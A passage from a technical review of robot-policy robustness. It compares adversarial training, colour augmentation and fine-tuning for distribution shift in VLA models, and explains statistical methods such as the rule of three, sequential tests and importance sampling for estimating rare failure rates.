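| Gestures, standard | 98.4 | 2 misread gestures |
| Gestures, budget of 1 | 92.8 | 2 misread gestures |
| Gestures, budget of 2 | 71.9 | 18 misread gestures |
| Following, standard | 84.7 | 7 passed |
| Following, level 1 | 76.8 | 5 passed |
| Following, level 2 | 73.4 | 4 passed |
| Following, level 3 | 53.2 | 0 passed |

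The standard following network passed every scenario, but an adversarial laser reading could make it drive forward with a large object 10 cm ahead. The networks with a guarantee could not make that mistake. At levels 1 and 2, they failed only while driving forward, in situations close to those the rule covered.

Four of the gesture scenarios involved mild distribution shifts: one had a surgical mask, one had direct sunlight and two had artificial lighting. Training with a budget of 2 raised the number of errors from zero to eight in these four scenarios and from two to ten in the other three. The training therefore made the network worse in general, not just less robust to shifts.

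Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, tested 456 models to see whether newer methods had removed the tradeoff. One experiment measured whether adversarial training helps with distribution shift. They trained networks to steer a car on images from summer and winter, then ran each network 100 times in simulation in each of four conditions: summer, winter, autumn and night. Adversarial training led to more crashes in autumn and at night, the two conditions not in the training images, and standard training gave the best driving across all four. Networks trained against large perturbations also crashed in summer and winter, so part of the decline was again a general loss of driving skill.

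The gesture experiment was more favourable to adversarial training. A large vision transformer trained with a budget of 8, and with adversarial changes to its weights as well, reached 88.9% accuracy on newly collected images and 89.7% under a gradient search. With standard training, the same model reached 85.9% and 20.8% respectively, so adversarial training did not measurably reduce its accuracy on the new images. A smaller transformer with standard training reached 94.1% on the new images but 0.8% under the search. Lechner and colleagues concluded that the drawbacks of adversarial training still outweighed the benefits overall, though larger models and better training methods might eventually close the gap.

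These results differ from those at ETH Zurich, possibly because the perturbations were of a different kind. Calculated pixel patterns have little in common with autumn leaves or darkness, while the ETH adversary's forces and orientation errors are much closer to what happens when a robot slips on a wet surface. Training against an adversary may help with a distribution shift only when the adversary and the shift disturb the robot in similar ways.

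### A spotlight and the loss of colour

A policy can improve on both tests and still get worse at its tasks. Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026) found this in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* with SmolVLA, a small VLA with about 500 million parameters. Their search framework, FLARE, adjusts six numbers that set a spotlight's colour (three numbers), intensity, height and beam angle. Each search runs 300 trials, the first 50 at random, and favours spotlights that move the gripper far from its normal path and make the task fail. The chosen spotlight stays the same in every episode, whereas the random baseline uses a new one in each of the 500 episodes per suite.

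The researchers trained one version of SmolVLA on unaltered images and another with broad colour augmentation, which randomly rotated hues by up to 180°, so that red could become any other colour. It also varied saturation and brightness widely, and contrast and sharpness slightly. The table gives success rates in simulation, and its last column covers a check in which the policy received only greyscale images.

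| LIBERO suite | Training | Normal light (%) | Random spotlights (%) | Optimized spotlight (%) | Greyscale (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Standard | 81.2 | 15.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Spatial | Augmented | 79.4 | 77.4 | 78.8 | 80.1 |
| Object | Standard | 89.4 | 7.8 | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| Object | Augmented | 89.8 | 91.6 | 93.2 | 90.5 |
| Long | Standard | 58.4 | 22.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Long | Augmented | 50.2 | 49.2 | 47.2 | 47.8 |

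Random spotlights were enough to cause most of the damage to the standard version, and augmentation repaired nearly all of it. Augmentation worked against both random and optimized spotlights, as the shared-cause hypothesis predicts. But Watanabe and colleagues don't state whether they ran a new search against the augmented version. If they reused the spotlight that FLARE found for the standard version, a new search might find a more damaging one.

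Randomized training did not protect the humanoid policies from an adversarial search, but it is much easier to train a policy to handle a fixed lamp with six settings than a sequence of disturbances that responds to the robot.

In the greyscale check, the augmented version performed about as well as it did with colour, so it had largely stopped using colour. The standard version almost always failed without colour. Ordinary LIBERO scores don't reveal this difference because LIBERO tasks rarely require a robot to distinguish objects of the same shape by colour.

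The researchers then fine-tuned SmolVLA and π0.5 for a physical arm with two cameras. In one task, the arm put a red ball in a black bin, so it did not need colour to choose the object. In the other, it had to pick the red or the blue ball as instructed. They ran 40 trials of the first task and 80 of the second in each condition.

| Model and training | One ball: normal → spotlight (%) | Choice of colour: normal → spotlight (%) |
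|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA, standard | 67.5 → 0.0 | 78.8 → 21.3 |
| SmolVLA, augmented | 77.5 → 67.5 | 48.8 → 37.5 |
| SmolVLA, ChromaGuard | 85.0 → 67.5 | 95.0 → 88.8 |
| π0.5, standard | 77.5 → 25.0 | 47.5 → 18.8 |
| π0.5, augmented | 77.5 → 77.5 | 40.0 → 47.5 |
| π0.5, ChromaGuard | 80.0 → 77.5 | 51.3 → 55.0 |

Augmentation protected SmolVLA from the spotlight when there was only one ball. When it had to choose a colour, its success rate in normal light fell from 78.8% to 48.8% (39 of 80 trials). In 37 of the 41 failures the robot grasped the wrong ball, so it was choosing between red and blue at about chance level.

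ChromaGuard, the researchers' remedy, uses the same augmentation but never changes the hue. During training, a red ball may look paler, darker or more vivid, but it never turns blue while the instruction still asks for red. Trained this way, SmolVLA did not need to ignore hue to cope with the spotlight. It succeeded in 95.0% of colour-choice trials in normal light and 88.8% under the spotlight, better than the standard version in both conditions.

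The researchers describe ChromaGuard as adversarial training, and its stated objective has the same form as the one above, with image alterations in place of $\delta$. But searching for the worst alteration would take too much computation, so they draw alterations at random. The study therefore compares two versions of random training and does not test training on alterations found by search.

ChromaGuard also helped with similar colours. When SmolVLA had to choose between red and pink, which differ mainly in saturation and brightness, the ChromaGuard version succeeded in 82.5% of trials in normal light and 72.5% under the spotlight, compared with 65.0% and 20.0% for the standard version. Narrowing the ranges of the saturation and brightness alterations reduced success at choosing between red and blue under the spotlight from 88.8% to 45.0%.

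The results for π0.5 are less informative about whether ChromaGuard preserves the ability to distinguish colours, because π0.5 had little of that ability even after standard training. It grasped the wrong ball in 35 trials and succeeded in 38. Watanabe and colleagues suspect that its pretraining is the cause. ChromaGuard did protect π0.5 from the spotlight in the one-ball task.

### Training for one shift can weaken another

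The competition hypothesis can also apply between two distribution shifts. In *VLA-Retain*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tuned five VLAs on images with either changed camera views or sensor noise. They updated only the visual module, which turns images into features for the rest of the model. They tested each model before and after tuning on the same 10,030 LIBERO-Plus episodes, which cover seven kinds of change. The table shows the results of tuning for camera changes, with the last three columns in percentage points.

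| Model | Success with changed camera (%) | Average change on the six other shifts | Largest loss on another shift | Change on ordinary LIBERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 55.2 → 94.5 | +1.4 | −2.8 | −0.55 |
| π0.5 | 70.7 → 92.7 | −0.3 | −3.9 | −0.70 |
| InternVLA-A1.5 | 80.8 → 83.4 | −5.2 | −12.4 | −0.30 |
| NORA-1.5 | 6.0 → 34.7 | −10.1 | −17.8 | −13.40 |
| X-VLA | 19.6 → 89.0 | −4.6 | −10.7 | −3.80 |

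X-VLA gained 69.4 points on camera changes but lost an average of 4.6 points on the other shifts. OpenVLA-OFT gained on both measures. A developer therefore cannot predict from a large gain on the chosen shift how a policy will perform on the others. X-VLA's success across all episodes still rose by 7.0 points, so an overall score can hide a loss on the other shifts.

These losses could come from competition between shifts, but tuning can also make a model forget its ordinary tasks. X-VLA lost 3.8 points on ordinary LIBERO, so forgetting could account for most of its average loss, though not for the 10.7 points it lost on one shift. NORA-1.5 lost more on the ordinary tasks than on the other shifts. InternVLA-A1.5 provides the best evidence for competition, because its score barely changed on ordinary LIBERO but fell 5.2 points on average when conditions changed.

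Tuning for sensor noise had smaller side effects. Four of the five models lost an average of 1.0 to 2.5 points on the other shifts, and OpenVLA-OFT gained 0.3. Across both kinds of tuning, the average change on other shifts was negative in eight of ten cases, and in six of those the 95% confidence interval was entirely below zero.

The models also became worse at following reworded instructions in nine of the ten cases, although the tuning changed only how they process images. The rest of each model had learned to work with the original visual features, but it now receives the tuned ones with every instruction. A small change to those features could affect how the model links words to objects.

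Xu and colleagues tried several remedies. Training on five of the seven kinds of change together gave every model a better overall result than training on camera changes or noise alone, but each model still got worse on at least one kind. They also combined the model weights from before and after camera tuning. With a mix of 75% tuned and 25% original weights, X-VLA kept a gain of 59.8 points on camera changes and no longer had an average loss on the other shifts. A method that keeps the tuned features close to the original ones also worked for X-VLA, but it made OpenVLA-OFT lose 23.1 points on the other shifts.

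The benchmark has no adversarial test, so it can't show whether training for camera changes made the policies more or less resistant to an adversarial search. But if that training can lower success under other ordinary shifts, a developer shouldn't assume that it will also protect against such a search.

### Does information theory require a trade-off?

Tai (2026), in *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free*, argues from information theory that a trade-off is unavoidable for any VLA. The argument uses mutual information, written $I(U;V)$, which measures how much knowing $U$ reduces uncertainty about $V$. Let $X$ be the original observation, $\delta$ the perturbation and $\tilde X$ the perturbed observation. The policy's actions on the two observations are $A$ and $\tilde A$, and the demonstrator's action is $A^*$. The bound is

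$$\underbrace{I(A^*; A)}_{\text{capability}} + \underbrace{I(A; \tilde A) - I(A; \delta)}_{\text{robustness}} \;\le\; H(A^*) + I(X; \tilde X)$$

where $H(A^*)$ is the uncertainty about the demonstrator's action before seeing what the policy does.

The proof bounds each term separately, then adds the bounds. Capability is at most $H(A^*)$, because the policy's action can't contain more information about the demonstrator's action than that action's entropy. The policy computes its two actions from the two observations, so the actions can't share more information than the observations do. The term $I(A;\delta)$ is never negative, so subtracting it can't raise the total.

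Tai's bound does not prove the paper's conclusion that changes to a policy must trade capability against robustness within a fixed budget. The budget is the sum of two separate maximums, so the inequality still holds when a policy reaches both. In Tai's own example, the right action is to copy the observation and the perturbation is independent of the observation, so a policy that copies its input has the highest possible capability and robustness at once. A trade-off may still exist for other reasons.

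Tai's budget is also too large to limit OpenVLA at perturbations of 8 brightness steps. OpenVLA chooses among 256 values for each of seven action components, so its actions carry at most $7 \ln 256 \approx 38.8$ nats of information (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The uncertainty about the demonstrator's action is at most about 27 nats in the LIBERO data. Capability and robustness can therefore total no more than about 66 nats. Tai estimates the budget at about 3,900 nats for perturbations of this size, or between 86 and 142 nats with a tighter calculation based on OpenVLA's image encoder.

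The bound's assumptions also limit how well it applies to deployed policies. It assumes that the right action stays fixed and that the perturbation affects the policy only through its observations. It excludes shifts that change which scenes the robot encounters, so it can't show whether adversarial robustness helps or harms robustness to those shifts. Its measure of robustness also differs from task success. A policy that reversed every movement under a perturbation could get a perfect score, because the original action could easily be worked out from the reversed one.

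Tai also compares an unprotected OpenVLA with four defended versions, but lists the same capability, 7.54 nats, for all five. With no measured loss of capability, the comparison doesn't support the claim of a trade-off.

### An experiment that could decide

The spotlight study nearly tests the two hypotheses, because it includes random changes, a search and tasks that require colour, but it lacks a policy trained against a search. A decisive experiment would train four copies of one policy with the same demonstrations and amount of computation. One copy would get standard training, one broad colour augmentation, one augmentation that preserves hue, and one adversarial training that repeatedly searches for the worst lamp.

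Another copy could use the method that Peng, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe in *What to Ignore, What to React*. During reinforcement learning, they create two altered versions of each scene. In one, they remove irrelevant objects and change the background, so the right action stays the same. In the other, they move the target object, so the right action may change. With $o$ as the original observation, the training loss is

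$$L = L_{\text{RL}} + \alpha\, D\big(\pi(o), \pi(o_{\text{same}})\big) - \beta \min\!\big(c,\; D\big(\pi(o), \pi(o_{\text{moved}})\big)\big)$$

where $D$ measures the difference between two distributions of actions. The second term penalizes a change in action when only the background differs, and the third rewards a change when the target has moved, up to a limit $c$. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the strength of each. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, the method raised average success under unfamiliar visual changes by 16.62 percentage points for π0.5 and 9.10 for OpenVLA. It also helped with lighting changes, which the altered scenes did not include.

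The experiment would measure each copy's success in clean conditions, under random lamps, under shifts absent from training, such as a moved camera, and under a new search with the same number of trials for every copy. It would also include tasks where the right action depends on colour. The physical colour tests had 80 trials per condition, which gave a margin of error of about ±10 points, so detecting smaller effects would require more trials. The researchers would also need to train each copy several times to separate the method's effect from chance.

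| Result for the copies that best resist the search | Hypothesis it supports |
|---|---|
| They also do better under unfamiliar shifts and keep their success on colour tasks | Shared cause |
| They do worse under unfamiliar shifts or on colour tasks, whatever the training method | Competition |
| They do worse on colour tasks only if training also changed the hue | Competition only where training removes useful information |

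The spotlight results support the last of these outcomes, but only for one small model and one kind of lamp. The experiment is worth repeating with camera movement, because a policy can't learn to ignore where an object appears in the image and still reach for it.

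## How low a failure rate can testing establish?

The physical colour tests measured success rates to within about ten percentage points, but safety can depend on much lower failure rates. A household robot that attempts 50 tasks a day and fails dangerously once in 10,000 episodes will have a dangerous failure about every 200 days. To rule out a failure rate that high with ordinary trials, a tester needs about 30,000 episodes without a dangerous failure. Concentrating on the conditions most likely to cause failure can cut that number sharply, but the estimated failure rate is correct only if the tester hasn't overlooked some other kind of failure.

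### What a run of successes proves

If a policy succeeds in $k$ of $n$ independent episodes, its estimated success rate is $\hat S = k/n$, with a standard error of $\sqrt{\hat S(1-\hat S)/n}$. Ten successes in 20 trials give a standard error of 11 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 28% to 72%. Intervals computed this way contain the true rate in about 95% of experiments.

The formula is unreliable when the observed success rate is near 0% or 100%. After 20 successes in 20 trials, it gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that the policy can never fail. Gao and colleagues recommend Wilson or Clopper–Pearson intervals for such cases. For 20 successes in 20 trials, the Clopper–Pearson lower bound on the success rate is 83.2%. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), which evaluates a system that generates robot policies automatically, lists the Wilson intervals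 for ten trials. The interval is 60% to 98% for nine successes and 72% to 100% for ten.

A perfect record also has a simpler rule. If the policy fails with probability $p$, the chance of no failures in $n$ independent episodes is $(1-p)^n$. The upper bound on $p$ is the value at which this chance drops to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is the rule of three, and the 3 comes from $-\ln 0.05 \approx 3.0$. The upper bound on the failure rate is 13.9% after 20 trials, which means a success rate of at least 86.1%, and 5.8% after 50. The Clopper–Pearson figure of 83.2% for 20 trials is lower because a two-sided interval splits the 5% error probability into 2.5% on each side.

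The table gives the number of failure-free episodes each bound requires. The last column is based on the speed of AutoEval, an automated test station for robot arms. Gao and colleagues report that one station ran about 850 episodes a day on a drawer task.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free episodes | Time on one station |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | under an hour |
| 1% | 299 | 8 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 3.5 days |
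| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 35 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 352 days |

More stations would shorten the wait, but scoring errors also limit how low a failure rate such a test can establish. AutoEval uses a learned classifier to score each episode as a success or failure, and its developers required an accuracy above 95%. If a policy failed once in 10,000 episodes and a classifier scored 1% of episodes wrongly, there would be about 100 wrong scores for every real failure. A person would have to check every reported failure, and the classifier would still score some real failures as successes.

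One failure in the run raises the bound from about $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$. If an engineer then retrains the policy to fix the problem, the count starts again from zero, because the earlier episodes tested a different policy.

The rule also assumes independent trials, but Gao and colleagues warn that robot trials often share a setup, an operator or a long continuous run. Suppose a robot completes 50 episodes in each of 20 kitchens without failing. If failures come from features of the kitchen, such as a dark floor, the effective sample is 20 kitchens. The upper bound on the share of kitchens where the robot fails is then 13.9%, whereas 1,000 independent episodes would give an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate.

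Above all, the bound holds only for the distribution that the tester sampled. The simple ETH Zurich policy, for example, never failed under random pushes but did fail against an adversary. A bound can carry over to a different place if the tester knows how much more common each condition could be there. If no condition is more than $M$ times as common as in the test, the failure rate is at most $M$ times as high. In the earlier example of two policies, policy A's failure rate rises from 0.5% to 20% where its five bad conditions are 40 times as common. No number of trials can bound the failure rate under a condition that the test could never produce.

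### Comparing two policies

Developers more often want to know which of two policies is better, and small samples are rarely enough to tell. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) gives the example of one policy with 13 successes in 20 trials and another with 14, which is too little evidence to rank them. If the true success rates are 60% and 70%, a tester needs about 356 independent trials per policy for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of trials needed. Starting both policies from the same initial states can reduce that number, because only the pairs with different outcomes then count as evidence.

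Testers often check the results as they come in and stop when one policy seems clearly ahead. With an ordinary significance test, this makes false positives more likely, because each look is another chance for luck to pass as a real difference. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, developed a test that allows stopping at any time. It starts with an evidence score $X_0 = 1$ and updates it after each pair of trials:

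$$X_n = \big(1 + \xi_n\,(r_{\text{new}} - r_{\text{old}})\big)\, X_{n-1}$$

Here $r_{\text{new}}$ and $r_{\text{old}}$ are the two policies' scores, between 0 and 1. $\xi_n$, also between 0 and 1, is like the stake in a bet, and the tester must set it before seeing the result. With a stake of 0.5, a pair in which only the new policy succeeds multiplies the running score by 1.5, a pair in which only the old one succeeds halves it, and a tie leaves it unchanged. The tester declares the new policy better once the running score reaches 20. If the new policy is no better, the running score doesn't grow on average, and its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the tester checks it.

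Snyder and colleagues applied the test to the results of an earlier study that compared a pretrained manipulation policy with policies trained for one task each. The study used 2,000 simulated episodes over five tasks. The best sequential method needed 1,280 of them when each episode counted only as a success or a failure, while the new test needed 598 when it gave partial credit for completed steps. On physical robots, the study used 500 episodes, the best sequential method needed 376, and the new test with partial credit needed 286.

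Comparing policies by partial credit is slightly different from comparing their failure rates, since the policy that gets further on average isn't necessarily the one that fails less often. Stopping early also saves little testing when both policies rarely fail, because nearly every pair is a tie. With failure rates of 1 and 2 in 10,000, about 3 pairs in 10,000 have different outcomes. At a stake of 0.5, reaching a score of 20 takes at least eight wins, and it would take about 27,000 pairs of episodes on average to get eight pairs with different outcomes.

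### Adding simulated trials to physical ones

Simulated episodes are cheap, but a simulator may be too easy or too hard. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, use a small number of paired trials to correct for this. They run the policy on the same object and starting position in reality and in simulation, then run many more simulations without a physical counterpart. The simplest version of their estimate is

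$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} s_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - s_i)$$

where $y_i$ is the result of a physical trial, $s_i$ the result of its simulated counterpart, and $s_j$ the result of one of the $N$ additional simulations. Suppose a policy succeeds in 80% of 1,000 simulations. In 50 paired trials, it succeeds in 78% of the simulated ones and 68% of the physical ones. The simulator is too optimistic by 10 points, so the corrected estimate is 70%.

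Researchers tested a diffusion policy that had learned to put a tomato on a plate, using about 120 other objects, most of them toy kitchen items. For 60 objects tested both physically and in simulation, the two sets of scores had an average correlation of 0.72. Adding 700 simulated objects narrowed the 90% confidence interval from 18.7 points to 16. The simulations saved over 25% of the work needed to get an interval that narrow from physical trials alone. For a version of π0 tuned to put objects in a box, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving was just over 20%.

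The saving vanished when the hardest of π0's four starting positions was left out. The simulator results distinguished that position from the easy ones, but they didn't predict which trials would go badly in the other three, and the correlation fell to about −0.05. The method still gave a valid interval, but it was no narrower than the interval from physical trials alone.

More simulations help only up to a point. With π0, the interval had almost stopped shrinking after 500 additional simulations, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty came from the 60 paired trials. The number of paired trials also limits how low a failure rate the method can establish. Even if simulation and reality agreed in all 60 pairs, by the rule of three they could still disagree in up to 4.9% of cases, and the robot could fail in all of those. The guarantee also assumes that the paired and additional objects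 come from the same distribution. In these experiments, the additional objects came from a separate library of 3D models, which the researchers had filtered for similarity to the real objects.

### Turning a search into a probability

A search finds failures quickly, but the share of its trials that fail overstates the robot's failure rate because the search concentrates on bad conditions. Importance sampling corrects for this bias. The tester draws conditions from a distribution, called the proposal, that makes failures common, and then weights each failure by how much more or less likely its condition is in normal use than under the proposal.

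Let $p(x)$ be the probability density of condition $x$ where the robot will work, $g(x)$ its density in the proposal, and $f(x)$ the probability that the policy fails in it. The overall failure rate is

$$\mu = \int f(x)\,p(x)\,dx = \int f(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{g(x)}\,g(x)\,dx = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim g}\!\left[f(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{g(x)}\right]$$

The middle step multiplies and divides by $g(x)$, which turns the failure rate into an average over the proposal. The tester can estimate that average from $n$ episodes:

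$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_i)}{g(x_i)}\,c_i$$

where $c_i$ is 1 if episode $i$ failed and 0 otherwise. If the proposal makes a condition 100 times as common as it is in normal use, each failure there counts as one hundredth of a failure. The division works only where $g(x)$ is above zero, so the proposal must cover every condition in which the policy can fail.

Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, give the number of ordinary trials that a tester needs for a relative standard error of $\rho$, meaning a standard error of $\rho$ times the failure rate:

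$$n = \frac{1-\mu}{\mu\,\rho^2}$$

Suppose glare from a window occurs in 1% of a robot's episodes and makes it fail in 1% of those, and the robot never fails otherwise. Its failure rate is 1 in 10,000, and measuring this with a relative standard error of 10% takes about a million ordinary trials. If a tester runs the robot only in glare, the failure rate is 1%, and the same precision takes 9,900 trials, of which about 99 fail. The tester weights each failure by 0.01, because glare is 100 times as common in the test as in use, and estimates the failure rate in use as $99 \times 0.01 / 9{,}900$, or 1 in 10,000.

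Now suppose a loose cable also snags the arm in 1 of every 5,000 episodes without glare. The true failure rate is about 3 in 10,000, but the glare test still gives an estimate of 1 in 10,000, with the same apparent precision. More glare trials would not correct the estimate, because the proposal never samples the episodes without glare in which the snags happen.

The tester could instead draw half the episodes from glare and half from normal use. This mixture satisfies the coverage condition, so the estimate is correct on average. But in 19,800 episodes the tester can expect only about two snags and has a 14% chance of seeing none. If there are none, the estimate is again about 1 in 10,000, and the tester cannot detect the error from the data. Measuring the snags with a relative standard error of 10% would take about 500,000 episodes without glare, unless somebody discovers that cables cause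 them and adds cables to the proposal. Importance sampling therefore saves trials only on kinds of failure the tester already knows how to produce.

### Learning from weaker versions of a policy

The best proposal depends on $f(x)$, which the tester doesn't know. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) derived this proposal and found a way to approximate it for policies that almost never fail. Their study is the founding work on using a learned search to estimate the failure rates of reinforcement-learning policies.

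The variance of $\hat\mu$ depends on the proposal only through the average of $(p/g)^2 f$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$\mathbb{E}_{g}\!\left[\left(\frac{p}{g}\right)^{2} f\right] \;\ge\; \left(\mathbb{E}_{g}\!\left[\frac{p}{g}\sqrt{f}\right]\right)^{2} = \left(\int p(x)\sqrt{f(x)}\,dx\right)^{2}$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on $g$, and the two sides are equal when $g(x)$ is proportional to $p(x)\sqrt{f(x)}$. The best proposal therefore weights $p(x)$ by the square root of the failure probability. If two conditions are equally common and the policy always fails in one but fails only 1% of the time in the other, the tester should sample the first 10 times as often, not 100 times.

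Uesato and colleagues approximated $f$ by training a network to predict, from an episode's starting condition, whether the episode would fail. Their main test case was a simulated humanoid with 21 joints that had to stay standing from a random starting pose. After about 300,000 training episodes, it fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Training the network to predict falls using episodes from the finished policy would have taken more episodes than training the policy itself.

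The researchers instead trained the predictor on the last 200,000 training episodes. Earlier versions of the policy had fallen much more often, partly because they were less skilled and partly because training adds random noise to the actions. The predictor's inputs were the starting pose, the stage of training and the amount of noise, so the researchers could use it to predict falls by the finished policy with no noise added.

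The search for failures draws 10,000 starting poses at random, which takes very little computation, and runs the policy only from the pose with the highest predicted risk of a fall. It repeats this until the humanoid falls. The second test case was a simulated racing car on random tracks, where any contact with a wall counted as a failure. The table gives the expected number of episodes before the first failure, as the median and range over five separately trained policies.

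| Task | Random starting conditions | Chosen with the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 (200–2,700) | 5 (3–11) |
| Humanoid | 110,000 (60,000–180,000) | 33 (19–56) |

Random testing would take 77 hours on average to find a fall on the humanoid, while the guided search took 6 minutes after 70 minutes of training the predictor. A tester who stopped after 100,000 random episodes would have had a 40% chance of seeing no falls. Uesato and colleagues also tried rerunning the starting conditions that had caused failures in training. This usually found a fall sooner than random testing, but for one of the five humanoids it found none, because the policy had learned to handle those poses.

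To estimate the rate of falls, they drew poses at random and accepted each with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted failure probability, which samples from the proposal derived above. They then divided each failure by that square root to correct for the selection. The estimate was within a factor of three of the true rate, with 95% confidence, after 15,000 episodes, while random testing needed 510,000. For the racing car, the two methods needed 750 and 11,000 episodes. Estimating the rate takes far more episodes than searching for a failure because the search can stop at the first one it finds, while the estimate has to account for all of them.

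The same method also helped in choosing among 50 versions of the humanoid's policy saved at different points in training. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it couldn't rank those 36. Choosing by the guided estimate gave a version at least three times as reliable as choosing by random testing. Later versions were not always safer, so a developer who kept the last one could have kept a worse policy.

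All this assumes that weak and strong versions of a policy fail in related ways. The predictor must distinguish dangerous poses from safe ones, but its estimate of the overall failure rate can be wrong. If it overestimates the failure probability of every pose by a factor of ten, the ranking stays the same and the weights cancel the error. But if the finished policy has a new weakness, the predictor may rate the poses that expose it as safe. The test will then seldom sample those poses, and the estimate will usually be too low.

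Uesato and colleagues could check whether their guided estimate had overlooked failures because they had run the humanoid 20 million times to measure its true failure rate. A tester with a physical robot can't run that many trials. As partial protection, Uesato and colleagues suggest running the random and guided estimates side by side, which takes at most twice as much testing as the random estimate alone, and using the random estimate if it finds several failures. This catches an overlooked failure only if it is common enough to appear in random trials.

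The assumption is more doubtful after a policy has been fine-tuned to fix its failures. A predictor trained only on the simple ETH Zurich policy's first set of falls would have directed most trials to leftward pushes, but the weakness that remained after fine-tuning was to rightward pushes.

### Disturbances that change during an episode

The humanoid's predictor chose only the starting pose. Many failures depend on a sequence of disturbances, and a proposal for the whole sequence would have to cover an enormous number of possibilities. Corso and colleagues instead use a proposal that chooses one disturbance at a time after observing the current state, as the ETH Zurich adversary did with its pushes. The weight of the episode is then a product over its steps:

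$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{p(\delta_t \mid s_t)}{g(\delta_t \mid s_t)}$$

where $\delta_t$ is the disturbance and $s_t$ the state at step $t$. Products like this vary wildly. A ratio of 0.95 at each of 200 steps gives a weight of about 0.00004, and a ratio of 1.05 gives about 17,000. A proposal that is slightly wrong at every step can therefore leave the whole estimate to a few episodes with huge weights.

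The test system was a pendulum balanced upright under random twisting forces. It fell, either left or right, in about 2 of every 100,000 episodes. Each method had 50,000 episodes to estimate this failure rate. With continuously varying forces, a single learned proposal usually found falls on only one side and underestimated the rate by 51%. With two proposals, each came to focus on a different side, and the average error dropped to 10%. Mixing in ordinary disturbances, which in theory protects against missed failures, didn't improve the estimates. One likely reason is that even 50,000 ordinary episodes would contain only about one fall.

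*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) trains the proposal on a graded measure of how close each episode came to failure, so near misses also provide information. It compares this method with others on four simulated systems, again with 50,000 episodes per estimate. The errors are averages over ten runs, as a percentage of the true failure rate.

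| System | Failures per 100,000 episodes | Random trials (%) | Single fixed proposal (%) | Corso and colleagues (%) | Delecki and colleagues (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2.0 | 81 | 53 | 47 | 6 |
| Car at a pedestrian crossing | 5.9 | 28 | 22 | 41 | 9 |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 2.2 | 54 | 26 | 91 | 18 |
| Fighter jet avoiding the ground | 6.6 | 74 | 113 | 94 | 9 |

Corso and colleagues' method was less accurate than random trials on three of the four systems. On both aircraft systems, it underestimated the failure rate by an average of 91%, which would make a system look about ten times safer than it is. In the first aircraft system, the fixed proposal tended to send the other aircraft in from below and neglected approaches from above. A poor proposal can thus make the estimate less accurate than one from random trials, and the tester has no true failure rate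 to check the estimate against.

The disturbances in these successes also consisted of at most six numbers per step. A camera image has thousands of pixels, so nobody should expect the same accuracy from a proposal that changes pixels freely.

When failure has degrees, a tester can also estimate its rate in stages. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) describes subset simulation, which splits a rare event into a nested series of more common ones. For a robot that falls once in 10,000 episodes, the tester might set four levels of increasing tilt, the last being a fall, so that one episode in ten reaches the first level and one in ten of those reaches the next, and so on. The tester estimates each of the four probabilities from a moderate number of episodes and multiplies them. Too few episodes at any stage can make the result badly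 wrong. The method also needs a measure of how close each episode came to failure, such as tilt. Uesato and colleagues ruled out the method for their humanoid because their test recorded only whether the robot fell.

Searches that look for a single likely failure, such as adaptive stress testing, don't estimate the total probability of failure. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) tries to do both. It combines a search for new failure regions with importance sampling to certify failure probabilities for sets of starting states.

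### Use on walking and manipulation policies

Since 2025, researchers have applied these ideas to learned robot policies mainly to improve training. He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, worked with a four-legged walking robot, VLAs on LIBERO and another benchmark, and both simulated and physical arms. They trained a network to score the risk of failure in each candidate scenario $x$, such as a patch of terrain or a push on the arm. For the walking robot, the proposal was

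$$g(x) = (1-\eta)\,\frac{\kappa(x)}{\sum_{x'}\kappa(x')} + \frac{\eta}{K}$$

where $\kappa(x)$ is the risk score, $K$ the number of candidates and $\eta$ a number above 0 and at most 1. The last term gives every candidate some chance, so a scenario that the network wrongly considers safe can still come up. Unlike the humanoid's predictor, this network learns from failures of the policy it is meant to improve, which works as long as that policy still fails often enough.

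Training on the selected scenarios reduced failure rates by 59% to 67% for walking and simulated manipulation, and by 8% to 25% on the VLA benchmarks. Most of the final systems also switch between the original policy and the retrained one, so the sampling doesn't account for the whole gain. In training, He and colleagues rescale the weights within the set of collected scenarios, which restores the normal frequencies only approximately. To estimate failure rates, they use the original weights, because rescaled ones can bias the result.

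Testers often don't need rare-event methods for manipulation policies in nominal conditions, because the policies still fail often enough for ordinary sampling to measure the rate. If a VLA fails in 3% of LIBERO episodes, the standard 2,000 episodes give an estimate of its failure rate with a relative standard error of about 13%, which is precise enough for most purposes. Rare-event methods become useful when a tester cares about a rarer outcome, such as the robot hitting a person's hand, or when physical trials are expensive.

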